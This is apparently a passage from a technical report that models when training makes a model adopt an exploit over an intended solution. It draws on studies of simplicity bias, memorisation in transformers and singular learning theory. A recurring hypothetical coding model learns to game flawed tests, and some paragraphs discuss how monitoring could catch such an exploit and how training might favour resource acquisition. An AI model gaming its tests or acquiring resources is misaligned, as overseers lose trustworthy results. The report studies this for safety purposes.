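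The number of contradicting examples needed corresponds to D/a, which fell as pretraining grew. Most of the models could learn the grammatical rule when no superficial rule competed with it, even after little pretraining. Pretraining therefore mainly changed which rule they preferred, as we would expect if it reduces the prior deficit. It may also have changed a, and these results can't separate the two effects. If each contradicting example were worth 4 bits, about as much as each of the earlier mislabelled photographs, the model pretrained on a billion words would have had a deficit of 40 to 120 bits.

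That range averages over very different tasks. For instance, the models had a strong tendency to learn rules about capital letters, but mostly did not learn rules about sentence length, even with no inoculation. When the grammatical rule was about irregular past-tense verbs and the competing rule was about title case, the model with the most pretraining needed 10 examples, while the models pretrained on 100 million and a billion words needed 100. An estimate of D for one exploit may therefore not help predict D for another.

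In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Lovering, Jha and colleagues tried to predict the required share from a separate measurement. They used prequential coding, with a classifier as the model, to count the bits needed to transmit a feature's labels. A feature that needs fewer bits is more "extractable". They then varied the share of training examples that contradicted the rival rule from 0% to 50%.

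Their first test used a small network and 200,000 strings of ten numbers, with "contains a 2" as the rival rule throughout. When the intended rule was "contains a 1", which is about as extractable as the rival, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the rival. When the intended rule was "the first number equals the last", which took about a thousand times as many bits, the network failed to learn it even when a large share of the examples contradicted the rival.

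They then fine-tuned language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of intended and rival rules and initial training sets of 2,000 examples. For each pair, they recorded the lowest share of contradicting examples at which the model became almost perfect. The easier the intended rule was to extract relative to its rival, the lower this share tended to be. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, which all date from 2018 or 2019. When the intended rule was easier to extract than its rival, the models often needed no contradicting examples.

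These findings agree with the tally that a larger deficit takes more evidence to overcome. But the tally also predicts that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the deficit, which a rank correlation doesn't test. The measured bits can't substitute for D either. Transmitting the labels for the "first equals last" rule took about 398,000 bits, although sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a model takes only 200,000 bits. Lovering and colleagues explain that the classifiers overfitted when they had seen few examples, so part of the total reflects inefficient learning.

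Lovering and colleagues also do not claim that extractability causes a model to use a feature, since they measured it without changing it. Related work on images suggests that ease of use can outweigh accuracy. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that image models sometimes relied on a feature with a simple, linear relationship to the labels even when a feature with a nonlinear relationship was more predictive.

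The experiments with contradicting examples all raised the share of those examples while keeping the amount of training roughly fixed, so their number rose too. These experiments show how much evidence was enough in each setting, but only experiments that vary the share and the number separately, like those with planted documents, can show which one matters.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated Lovering's design with rewards in place of labels. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, rewarding positive text if the prompt had the intended feature and negative text if it didn't. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the rival feature was the word "review" before the rating. When the intended feature was easiest to extract, the model did well on contradicting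 prompts without training on any. For three progressively harder features, it needed contradicting prompts to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of its training prompts.

In that hardest task, where contradicting prompts made up half of the training data, reward dropped sharply on prompts that had both features. The researchers suggest that the model may have seen too few examples of the intended feature to learn it, and instead learned to write negative text every time. The tally leaves out this possibility because it assumes that both solutions are available from the start. Cruz and colleagues also excluded runs in which training failed to reach a good policy on ordinary prompts, so their results describe what models learn when training goes fairly well.

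## Crossovers predicted and measured in supervised networks

Lovering and colleagues found that harder-to-extract rules tend to need more contradicting examples, but they did not predict how many. A stricter test of the tally is to estimate the deficit and the advantage separately, calculate where the crossover should come, and then train networks to see whether they switch there. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) did this for small image classifiers in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*.

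They start from the two-part code. Over N training examples, a solution's expected total is

total cost = model bits + N × excess bits per label

The excess is how many more bits a solution spends on an average label than the best possible predictor would. Each solution's cost is a straight line when plotted against N. A simple solution starts low and climbs quickly, while a complex one that predicts better starts high and climbs slowly. The two lines cross at

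N* = (difference in model bits) / (difference in excess bits per label)

This is D/d again, with the deficit on top and the average gain per example underneath.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

The task is a version of Colored MNIST, a standard test of whether a network relies on colour or shape. The network classifies handwritten digits as "5 or more" or "under 5". The images are split into two groups. In the first, digits labelled "5 or more" are red and the others are green. In the second, the colours are reversed.

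Marty and colleagues also put a watermark of 32 on-or-off pixels in the last column of each image. Each group has its own bank of random watermarks. A network that has memorised the banks can identify an image's group and then infer the label from the colour.

The researchers could adjust how well each cue worked. Flipping some labels makes the digit's shape less reliable. Making one group larger than the other makes colour useful by itself, and adding watermarks to the banks gives the network more to memorise.

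In the first scenario, three-quarters of the images belong to one group, no labels are flipped and there is no informative watermark. Colour predicts 75% of the labels, so encoding the labels given colour takes at least 0.81 bits per label. Shape predicts every label but takes more bits to describe. The network should therefore rely on colour when it has few examples and switch to shape when it has more.

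The second scenario corresponds to an exploit. The groups are the same size, so colour alone is useless. Each bank holds 50 watermarks, and 15% of the labels are flipped. A network that reads the digit's shape can be right at most 85% of the time, so its loss is at least 0.61 bits per label. The researchers coloured the digits to match the flipped labels, so a network that has learned all 100 watermarks can predict the wrong labels as well as the right ones. Compared with a shape-reading network that assigns its answer a probability of 0.85, it gains 2.7 bits on each wrong label and 0.23 bits on each right one, or 0.61 bits on average.

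### Estimating the two costs

To find the model bits for one cue, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other cues so that a network could learn only that one. They then used prequential coding to count the excess bits that accumulated while the network was still learning. By this measure, a cue is simple if a network learns it from few examples. Retraining after every example would have taken too long, so they retrained only at exponentially spaced dataset sizes.

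They measured the bits needed to encode each label by testing the resulting networks on fresh images from the original task. They also counted partly trained networks as candidates. A network that recognises only the rough shape of a digit predicts less well than a fully trained one but takes fewer bits to describe. The predicted winner at each dataset size is the candidate that needs the fewest bits in total to describe the network and encode the labels.

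The researchers then trained new networks on the full task, with all the cues available at once. They shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. The measured crossover is the dataset size at which shuffling the second cue starts to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the first.

Across all the versions of the task, the predicted and measured crossovers had a correlation of 0.976. A high correlation alone would allow every prediction to be wrong by the same factor, but the points also lay close to the line where the two are equal. Making colour less reliable brought forward the switch to shape, and making shape less reliable brought forward the switch to watermarks. Larger banks delayed the switch to watermarks, as the formula says they should. (One figure caption in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

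The networks switched cues gradually, whereas the calculation predicts a switch at a single dataset size. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network near the crossover can use some of each cue. Their list of candidates did not include such mixtures.

The close agreement is partly expected, because the model bits come from the learning curves of the same kind of network. If a cue takes many examples to learn by itself, it will probably take many when another cue is present. Still, it was not obvious that bit counts measured for each cue separately could be added up and compared to locate the switch. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch, so the researchers kept to a simple task and networks with two hidden layers.

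### The range of dataset sizes that favours the intended solution

The two scenarios set a lower and an upper limit on the amount of data for which the intended solution wins. A crude shortcut beats it below the lower crossover, and a complex rival that predicts better beats it above the upper one.

Suppose, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, that the colour rule takes 50 bits to describe and another 0.8 bits to encode each label. Reading the digit takes 450 bits to describe, and using the watermarks takes 1,650 bits but predicts every label. The table shows how the range depends on the number of bits needed to encode each label when reading the digit, which rises as more labels are wrong.

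| Cost per label of reading the digit | Intended solution starts to win | Intended solution stops winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 bits | 667 examples | 6,000 examples |
| 0.4 bits | 1,000 examples | 3,000 examples |
| 0.5 bits | 1,333 examples | 2,400 examples |
| 0.6 bits or more | never | never |

Better labels widen the range at both ends. If the labels are bad enough, the range disappears, and the network goes straight from the crude shortcut to the complex one at 2,000 examples.

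Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can regularise a network by keeping it from adopting an overly complex solution. In the second scenario, reliance on the digit's shape did peak at intermediate dataset sizes and then fall. But they tested the two limits on different versions of the task, so no single experiment showed a network moving from the colour shortcut to the digit and then to the watermarks. To use the upper limit, an engineer would also have to know how complex an exploit was before it appeared.

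### Transformers that switch during training

Marty and colleagues trained a separate network for each dataset size, so their results show which solution a new network learns. They don't show whether a network that already has one solution would move to another. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues followed individual networks through training. These were small transformers, the type of network used in language models, trained on newly generated sequences at every step.

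The sequences came from a fixed list of between 4 and 4,096 tasks, such as urns with different mixtures of balls. The researchers used three settings, each with two good solutions.

| Setting | What the transformer predicts | Generalising solution | Memorising solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The next ball from an unidentified urn | Use the counts of the balls drawn so far | Work out which urns on the list fit the draws |
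| Linear regression | The output for a new input, after some examples | Fit a linear rule to the examples | Work out which rules on the list fit the examples |
| Classification | The label of an item that appeared earlier in the sequence | Copy the label from the most similar earlier item | Recall the item's label from the list |

The generalising solution also works for tasks that are not on the list. The memorising solution usually predicts the training sequences better, but it has to store the list, so it resembles an exploit whose prior deficit grows with the number of tasks.

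With few tasks, the transformers memorised almost from the start. With an intermediate number, they first generalised and later moved to memorising. With many tasks, they often still had good generalisation after 100,000 steps. The switch at intermediate numbers contrasts with the results of Chen and colleagues, who never saw their polygon networks go from the pentagon to the better-fitting hexagon. Small training steps can evidently move a network to a better-fitting solution in some cases but not in others.

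Wurgaft and colleagues give the log-odds of memorising, in nats, as

log-odds = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising solution's average loss is. K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorising and generalising solutions in bits, and the factor ln 2 converts bits to nats. The remaining three parameters, α, β and γ, come from fitting the formula to the transformers' predictions. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover:

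N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

With α at 0 and β and γ at 1, this is the deficit divided by the average advantage, as in the simple tally.

In the simple tally, even odds mean that half of many separately trained networks would have the exploit. Wurgaft and colleagues instead treat each transformer's output as an average of the two solutions' predictions, weighted by the solutions' posterior probabilities, so at even odds a single network's output is halfway between the two predictions.

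### Evidence that accumulates sublinearly

The exponent 1 − α comes from how training slows down. After n training steps, a neural network's loss is typically still A/n^α above its final level, where A is a constant. Wurgaft and colleagues add up these amounts over N steps, get a total proportional to N^(1−α), and use it as the number of examples from which the network has effectively learned. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, 10,000 steps count as 100 examples and 40,000 steps count as only 200.

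The evidence then grows sublinearly, that is, more slowly than in proportion to training. When α = 0.5, twice as much evidence takes four times as much training, so doubling the deficit quadruples N*. The next table applies this to the coding example, which has a 30-bit deficit and no penalty on clean episodes. Each entry shows how many times later the crossover comes.

| α | Prior odds 1,000 times worse | Deficit doubles | Flawed tests 10 times rarer |
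|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 3.1 | 16 | 10,000 |

Sublinear evidence amplifies both the effect of any change that delays the crossover and the effect of errors in the estimates. With α = 0.5, overestimating the deficit by a factor of three makes the forecast nine times too late. Halving the number of flawed tests still delays the exploit more (by a factor of 4) than making the prior odds a million times worse (a factor of 2.8).

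The last column of the table probably overstates the effect for rare exploits. If flawed tests become ten times rarer and the crossover comes 100 times later, the exploit needs ten times as many exploitable episodes, 600 instead of 60. Souly and colleagues, however, found that the number of planted documents needed stayed nearly constant as their share of the data fell, possibly because the slowdown depends on how often a network has met a particular behaviour. If so, a network that first met flawed tests late in training would still learn quickly from them, and making those tests ten times rarer would delay the exploit only tenfold. Wurgaft and colleagues did not test this, because nearly all their training sequences came from tasks that bore on the choice between the two solutions.

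Sublinear evidence also changes what someone monitoring a training run would see. Suppose the evidence in the coding example grows with the square root of the number of episodes, scaled so that the crossover still comes at episode 3,000. By episode 1,500, the exploit has made up 21 of its 30 bits and the odds against it are about 440 to 1. In the linear case, it has made up 15 bits and the odds are about 33,000 to 1. If the network's behaviour follows the square-root odds, checking 300 attempts at flawed tests would have about an even chance of catching an exploit. The exploit's probability rises from 1% to 99% between about episode 1,820 and episode 4,470, which is twice as long as in the linear case.

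### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 maps. Each map uses checkpoints from 11 training runs to show how the transformers' behaviour depends on the number of tasks and the amount of training. The maps differ in setting, sequence length, number of task dimensions, and the width of the network's middle layers. For each map, they fitted the three parameters to 80% of the grid and tested the fit on the other 20%.

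The formula's predictions matched the transformers' closely. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns, the average R² was 0.97 for linear regression, and the average agreement was 0.92 for classification. The formula's probability of memorising also correlated with how close each transformer was to the memorising solution, at 0.98 or 0.99 in all three settings.

The formula uses only three parameters for a map that can have more than 900 combinations of task number and training time. But the test points come from the same grid as the fitted ones, so the test mostly measures whether the formula can interpolate between fitted points. Much of each map is also far from the boundary between the two regions, where a formula can predict well without placing the boundary exactly.

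Predicting when a longer run will switch is harder. For the balls and urns, the researchers extended training to 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. The time to the switch grew faster than the number of urns, as the formula predicts, because more urns increase the deficit and narrow the loss gap. However, the last two measured switches deviated from the prediction as the networks' progress towards memorising slowed.

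These runs also used a learning rate that declined over time. With a constant rate, some transformers stopped partway between the two solutions, although by the formula memorising should eventually take over completely. A declining rate helped, but not reliably. In linear regression, it worked after a 500-step warm-up, during which the rate gradually increases, but failed after a 5,000-step one.

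The description lengths are a weaker part of the calculation. The researchers wrote each solution as a short Python program, added any data it needed, such as the table of urns, and compressed the result with four standard compressors. They used the smallest file size as their estimate. This measures how much space a solution takes as code, but the calculation needs a measure of how hard the solution is for a transformer to learn.

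The exponent β corrects for some of the difference. If β is 0.5, file sizes of 10,000 and 2,500 bits count as 100 and 50, which shrinks the deficit from 7,500 bits to 50. When the researchers left β out, the formula penalised complexity far too heavily. So a compressed file size can't directly replace D in the tally, even when both solutions are short programs.

In three of the classification maps, this correction was not enough. The two programs compressed to about the same size, but the transformers strongly tended to memorise when there were few tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising program by five for these maps, which gave a good fit. A forecaster would not have known to do this without first seeing how the transformers behaved.

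The formula also excludes the start of training, when neither solution describes the network well. Without this restriction, it would imply that an untrained network generalises perfectly. Later in training, the comparison works because only two solutions matter in these settings. The researchers mention related work on sequences with four competing solutions, and expect they could extend the formula to that case.

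### Wider networks penalise complexity less

When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the transformers' middle layers, the networks memorised more. In the fitted formula, β fell exponentially with width, so a given difference in description length produced a smaller deficit.

This might mean that larger models reach complicated exploits sooner. The networks were tiny, though, with a standard hidden size of 64 and a range of only 32 to 512. A smaller complexity penalty would also help a complicated intended solution compete with a crude exploit. In the coding example, a larger model might be less likely to special-case inputs on problems it could solve properly, and more likely to learn an elaborate exception for flawed tests.

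### A different formula for the same switch

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied the same switch earlier that year in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on linear regression for 150,000 steps. For each list of tasks, they recorded the step at which the transformer did best on new tasks. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the transformer begins to move away from the generalising solution at this step.

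| Number of tasks | Turning point (training steps) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |

Increasing the number of tasks eightfold, from 16 to 128, increased the number of steps to the turning point less than sixfold. This need not contradict the faster-than-proportional growth that Wurgaft and colleagues found, because the turning point comes before the two solutions are level, and the learning rate was still rising in all four rows, which made later steps larger. If we add up the learning rates instead of counting steps, the last turning point came about 33 times as late as the first.

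In Carroll and colleagues' formula, evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the complexity penalty grows with the logarithm of that number. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the penalty is fixed and evidence accumulates at a slowing rate. Both predict a simple solution first and a better-fitting one later, so we can't tell which formula is right just by observing the switch. The difference matters in long runs because a logarithmic penalty soon becomes small relative to linearly growing evidence, whereas slowing evidence can delay the crossover by orders of magnitude.

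Carroll and colleagues measure complexity on the trained network itself, by checking how much its loss rises when they disturb its parameters. Unlike file compression, this accounts for what is easy for that particular network, but it only works for solutions that some network has already learned. No transformer had learned the memorising solution for long lists, so they could not measure its complexity. They therefore predicted the order of events but did not calculate when the switch would happen.

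Their measurements partly supported the explanation. The complexity of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks, and passed that of the generalising networks at about the point where the transformers began to generalise first. Above 32 tasks the memorising networks' complexity unexpectedly levelled off, perhaps because they had learned only an approximate version of the memorising solution.

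Both formulas also imply that the better-fitting solution eventually wins, however long the list of tasks. But in the experiments by Carroll and colleagues, transformers trained on 362 or more tasks never left the generalising solution. The researchers reached no firm conclusion about why. The memorising solution may have been too large for the network, the training may have been too short, or the networks may have become less able to change late in training.

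Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks, their transformers kept moving slowly towards memorising relative to generalising. That favours the explanation that training was too short, at least for their networks. But a network that moves ever more slowly may never switch within a practical training run. For an exploit with a large prior deficit and a small advantage in fit, it may therefore matter little in practice whether the switch would eventually happen.

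### From labels to exploits

Marty and colleagues' second scenario contains an exploit in this report's sense, because the watermark lets a network predict labels that are wrong. The scenario supports applying the tally to supervised training on flawed labels, at least when the flaws follow a pattern that the network can learn. The memorising transformers are a less close comparison, because their training signal contains no mistakes and the two solutions differ in whether they also work on new tasks.

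Applying these results to the coding model requires several inferences. Nobody has measured α for a model that learns to exploit flawed tests, so the crossover could come far later than the 3,000 episodes calculated earlier. In these experiments, the better-fitting solution had an advantage on ordinary training examples, whereas a conditional exploit gains nothing on 49 out of 50 tasks.

The networks also received the training label for every example. Even a network that relied entirely on the digit's shape received labels that only the watermarks could explain, and each of those labels pushed it towards using the watermarks. A coding model that learns from rewards gets no such push towards an exploit it never tries.

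## When the deficit grows with training: policies in reinforcement learning

The simple tally treats the exploit's prior deficit D as fixed, but in the formulas of Chen et al. and Carroll et al. it grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. Both formulas come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extended this theory to networks that learn from rewards.

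### How fast a solution's region shrinks

A trained network never matches a solution perfectly, and small imperfections matter more as data accumulates. If a network's average loss per example is 0.1 nats above the solution's, its total loss is 1 nat higher after 10 examples and 100 nats higher after 1,000. After n examples, only networks whose average loss is within about 1/n of the solution's keep much of their posterior probability. The region of parameter space that counts as "having the solution" therefore shrinks during training. If a complex solution's region shrinks faster than a simple one's, the complex solution's deficit grows.

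Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, describe a way to measure this speed. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. In the simplest case, for small ε,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Each time the tolerance ε halves, it takes another λ bits to specify the region.

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two networks of two parameters each. The first has loss w₁² + w₂², an ordinary bowl, and its λ is 1. The second has loss w₁²w₂⁴, which stays almost flat along two long valleys, and its λ is 1/4. Making the tolerance 16 times stricter shrinks the low-loss region 16-fold for the first network and only twofold for the second. For an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2. Many of a neural network's parameters can change without changing what it computes, so its λ can be far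 below half the parameter count.

### Watanabe's free energy formula

The statistician Sumio Watanabe worked out how this shrinkage affects a Bayesian posterior. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives the result as

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n

- **F_n** is the free energy, the negative logarithm of a region's total posterior weight before normalisation. A region with lower free energy is more probable.
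- **nL_n(w₀)** is the total loss of the best parameters, w₀, on the n training examples.
- **λ log n** is the complexity penalty. At a tolerance of 1/n the region's volume is roughly n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ log n.
- **(m − 1) log log n** is a small correction. The multiplicity m is a whole number, and when it is 1 the correction disappears.
- **R_n** is a remainder that stays about the same size, on average, as n grows. The prior over parameters affects the formula only through this term.

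Every term is in nats because the logarithms are natural. In bits, the penalty is λ log₂ n, so each doubling of the data adds λ bits.

The fixed deficit D belongs in the remainder. If the exploit's coefficient exceeds the intended solution's by δλ, the tally becomes

log-odds = −D − δλ log₂ n + nd

Suppose that δλ is 2 in the coding example, equivalent to the exploit needing four more precisely set parameters in an ordinary bowl. The crossover then moves from 3,000 episodes to about 5,500. By then, the growing part of the deficit has reached 25 bits, nearly as much as the original 30.

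In short runs, the terms that people usually drop can decide the outcome. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) notes that terms of order n, log n, log log n and constant size can all compete. Chen and colleagues are more confident in crossovers predicted to occur at large n, where a small error in λ or in the constant terms makes little difference.

### From loss to regret

Elliott and colleagues replace the loss with regret. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its regret G is the highest achievable average reward minus the policy's own average reward. Their posterior over network parameters w is proportional to

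exp(−nβG_n(w)) × prior(w)

Here n is the number of episodes, and G_n is the regret estimated from them. This treats reward as a log-likelihood, as in the control-as-inference framework. β is the inverse of the earlier temperature T and is unrelated to the KL coefficient, which is also written β. Elliott and colleagues set the inverse temperature to 1 when comparing solutions.

The episodes come from the policies the network had during training, which differ from the candidates being compared, so the estimate gives each episode a weight. If a candidate is three times as likely to produce an episode as the policy that produced it, the episode's regret counts three times.

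Under conditions that matter later, Elliott and colleagues prove that this posterior follows the same kind of formula:

F_n = nG_n + λ log n + smaller terms

The coefficient λ now describes how fast the region of nearly-as-good policies around a given policy shrinks. Regret is defined by the reward the network receives, including its flaws, so an exploit that outscores the intended solution has lower regret.

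### The crossover with a logarithm

Take a simple policy with regret G₁ and coefficient λ₁, and a more complex one with lower regret G₂ and a higher coefficient λ₂. Subtracting their free energies gives

F₁ − F₂ = n(G₁ − G₂) + (λ₁ − λ₂) log n

Writing δG for G₁ − G₂ and δλ for λ₂ − λ₁, both positive, this is

F₁ − F₂ = nδG − δλ log n

This difference is the log-odds, in nats, of the complex policy over the simple one. Setting it to zero gives the crossover:

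n* / log n* = δλ / δG

Because of the logarithm, this is log n* times the familiar ratio of the deficit to the gain per episode.

In Elliott and colleagues' experiment, two successive policies had average coefficients of about 126 and 329, so δλ is about 203. If the regret gap were 0.1, n*/log n* would be about 2,025, so the crossover n* would be about 20,000. Ignoring the logarithm would put it at about 2,000. The table shows how the complex policy's log-odds change as n increases.

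| Episodes | Evidence gained (bits) | Deficit (bits) | Log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 1,346 | −1,331 |
| 1,000 | 144 | 2,018 | −1,874 |
| 2,025 | 292 | 2,224 | −1,932 |
| 10,000 | 1,443 | 2,691 | −1,248 |
| 20,063 | 2,894 | 2,894 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 4,328 | 3,012 | +1,316 |

The complex policy's log-odds fall at first, because early doublings of the data come quickly and each adds 203 bits to its deficit. They are lowest at about episode 2,025, the same point at which the calculation without the logarithm predicts even odds. After that, the evidence grows faster than the deficit. Near the actual crossover, the log-odds rise by about 0.13 bits per episode, so the complex policy's probability goes from 1% to 99% within about 100 episodes.

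The logarithm changes when the crossover happens much more than it changes how sensitive the crossover is to the parameters. For example, halving the regret gap moves the crossover from about 20,000 episodes to 43,000, slightly more than double.

### Policies in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a 13 × 13 grid with walls around the edge. An agent starts somewhere inside and must reach a goal square. The reward is 1, discounted by a factor γ for each move after the first, so shorter routes earn more. The goal can be anywhere in a fraction α of episodes and is in the top-left corner in the rest. "Go to the corner" is a simple policy that often works, like going right in CoinRun. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of agent and goal, so the researchers could calculate each policy's regret exactly.

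They trained 14 or 15 networks in each of twelve settings, with α from 0.4 to 0.7 and γ at 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99. The training algorithm was REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. The networks typically went through three policies, staying with each for a while and then changing quickly:

1. Move up or left at random, wherever the goal is.
2. Head for the top-left corner, but pass through the goal if it lies on the way.
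3. Take a shortest path to the goal.

The researchers then estimated the coefficients of 25 networks trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The estimates averaged 28 for the first policy, 126 for the second and 329 for the third, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The coefficient jumped and the regret dropped at each change of policy, as the theory predicts.

The coefficient was also not just a rescaled measure of regret. In the 23 runs that went through all three policies, the ratio of its rise to the fall in regret differed significantly between the two transitions. Towards the end of the third phase, the coefficient drifted down while the policy stayed the same, as the network came to implement it in simpler ways, so the penalty for a behaviour depends partly on how the network produces it.

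Both settings affected the transitions:

- **Discount rate.** A higher γ makes wasted moves cheaper, and the networks took longer to leave the first policy. At α = 0.6, a line fitted by Elliott and colleagues gives about 740 updates with γ = 0.97 and 990 with γ = 0.98.
- **Share of goals placed anywhere.** Each extra 0.1 of α delayed the switch from the first policy to the second by about 69 updates. This is awkward, because Elliott and colleagues argue that a higher α increases the incentive to leave the first policy.
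- **Skipped phases.** With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the networks went straight from the first policy to the third. With γ at 0.98 and α at 0.7, some did.

The skipping makes sense in terms of free energy. A higher α increases the third policy's advantage over the second, and a higher γ reduces the advantage the second has over the first from wasting fewer moves. Either change narrows the range of training over which the second policy has the lowest free energy.

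### Where the numbers go wrong

Elliott and colleagues claim only qualitative agreement, and their coefficients do not correctly predict when the crossover happens. Averaging over the starting positions gives a rough regret gap of 0.14 between the first two policies. With a δλ of 98, that puts the crossover at about 6,000 episodes. Each update used 9,600 parallel copies of the grid, so the crossover should have come within the first update. The fitted line puts it after about 990 updates, or at least 9.5 million episodes, which is more than a thousand times later.

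The predicted crossovers are also in the wrong order. For each policy to be the most probable in turn, the second must overtake the first before the third overtakes the second. The gap between the second and third policies is about 0.37, which would put their crossover at about 4,600 episodes, earlier than the crossover between the first and second. On these figures, the posterior would shift directly from the first policy to the third at about 5,000 episodes. The second would never be the most probable, although the networks spent a long time on it. A smaller β would delay all these crossovers but would not restore the middle phase.

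Errors in the coefficients could explain the wrong order. To estimate λ, the researchers let noisy updates move a trained network's parameters around nearby values, recorded the average rise in regret, and multiplied it by 1,000, their chosen value of nβ. An estimate of 329 means regret rose by about 0.33, in a task where even a perfect agent averages less than 1. That is a large disturbance, and λ is defined by very small ones. If the third policy's true coefficient were above about 385, the middle phase would reappear.

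The thousandfold delay is harder to explain by the coefficients. It suggests that each episode changed these networks much less than it would change an ideal Bayesian learner. So the experiment supports the order "simple first, complex later", but gives little reason to trust a crossover time calculated from λ.

### The penalty holds back exploits too

Rearranging the crossover formula gives the condition for the simple policy to stay ahead:

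δλ > (n / log n) × δG

Elliott and colleagues read this inequality as a warning about safety arguments, which often assume that training gets close enough to the best policy and that the best policy is safe. A simpler policy with more regret can remain more probable than the best one if training is short enough. In one of their runs, an agent whose training stopped after 2,000 updates would still have gone to the corner instead of the goal its designers wanted it to find.

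The inequality doesn't depend on which policy was intended. If the better-scoring policy is a complex exploit, the same penalty keeps the simpler intended solution ahead. In the coding example, the exploit gains 0.35 points on 2% of tasks, an average of 0.007 points per task. The table shows how much larger the exploit's coefficient must be for the growing penalty alone to keep it behind when β is 1.

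| Training episodes | Extra λ needed |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | 61 |
| 1,000,000 | 507 |
| 10,000,000 | 4,343 |

If an exploit's coefficient exceeded the intended solution's by 203, as the third gridworld policy's exceeds the second's, the exploit would stay behind for about 371,000 episodes. Nobody has measured this difference for an exploit in a language model. The difference could be very small for a conditional exploit that adds a short exception to the intended solution, and the logarithmic term would then do little to hold the exploit back.

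When the exploit is the simpler solution, the penalty favours it. Ignoring constant terms, an exploit with both a lower coefficient and lower regret leads at every amount of training. Elliott and colleagues mention that reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people prefer, can learn that longer answers are better without learning what makes an answer good. They also suggest, without testing it in their experiment, that acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than many policies tailored to separate tasks, so training could favour it even if it earned somewhat less reward.

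The coefficient might also help detect a conditional exploit. Elliott and colleagues re-estimated it using only episodes with the goal in the corner, where the second and third policies both score perfectly. The switch between them still often appeared as a spike or a change of slope. For a coding model, the equivalent would be detecting, from sound tests alone, a change in how the model treats flawed ones. But these estimates varied much more between runs, and each checkpoint took about five hours of GPU time even for a small network.

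### Chance, and the missing link to gradient descent

The proof assumes that an optimal policy receives the best possible return almost every time. This holds in the gridworld, where the same move always has the same effect, but can fail when outcomes are random. If a coding test passes at random half the time, even the best program sometimes fails, and a lucky attempt scores above the best achievable average. Elliott and colleagues can relax the assumption slightly, but say that going further will need new techniques. For a policy that is only locally optimal, such as an intended solution when a better-scoring exploit exists elsewhere, the proof also needs a limit on how noisy the regret estimates are.

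They also leave open how their posterior relates to where gradient descent ends up. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises the same reservation about the theory in general, though it notes that Khan and Rue derived stochastic gradient descent, among other optimisers, as an approximation of a single Bayesian update rule. Some evidence suggests that noisy training favours low coefficients. Lau and colleagues found that an image classifier reached a lower λ when they used a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, even though most of the runs reached almost zero training loss. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows mathematically that, among equally good solutions, gradient descent with added random noise drifts towards the more degenerate ones, where more directions leave the loss unchanged. But both results concern where training settles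 once the loss is nearly minimal, whereas an exploit has to draw training away from an intended solution that already scores well.

The posterior can also favour a policy that the network has never tried. Its estimate of a policy's regret is a weighted average over past episodes. In a deterministic environment, a policy that would have produced none of those episodes gets an estimate of zero, the best possible. The estimate is correct on average only because the network occasionally produces an episode that the policy would also have produced, and that episode gets a large weight. A REINFORCE update cannot credit an untried exploit in this way.

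## Language-model training, where the exploit must first be sampled

Reinforcement learning, unlike a Bayesian learner, can only reward what the model produces. If an exploit starts 30 bits behind the intended solution, the model will use the exploit in about one in a billion attempts at a task with a flawed test. Until the model first uses it, the exploit becomes more likely only if training on something else happens to raise its probability.

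### How the log-odds grow

Suppose that on a flawed test the model uses the exploit with probability p and the intended solution with probability 1 − p, and that the exploit earns g more reward. Let x = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the exploit's log-odds in nats.

A method called multiplicative weights multiplies each option's probability by exp(η × reward), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The exploit's odds grow by a factor of exp(ηg), so each update changes x by

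Δx = ηg

This method works like the tally, because it raises the exploit's log-odds by the same amount however rare the exploit is. But it requires the exploit's reward even if the model has never used the exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a similar ideal update for GRPO with a KL penalty. That update favours every successful answer, including answers that no sampled group contained.

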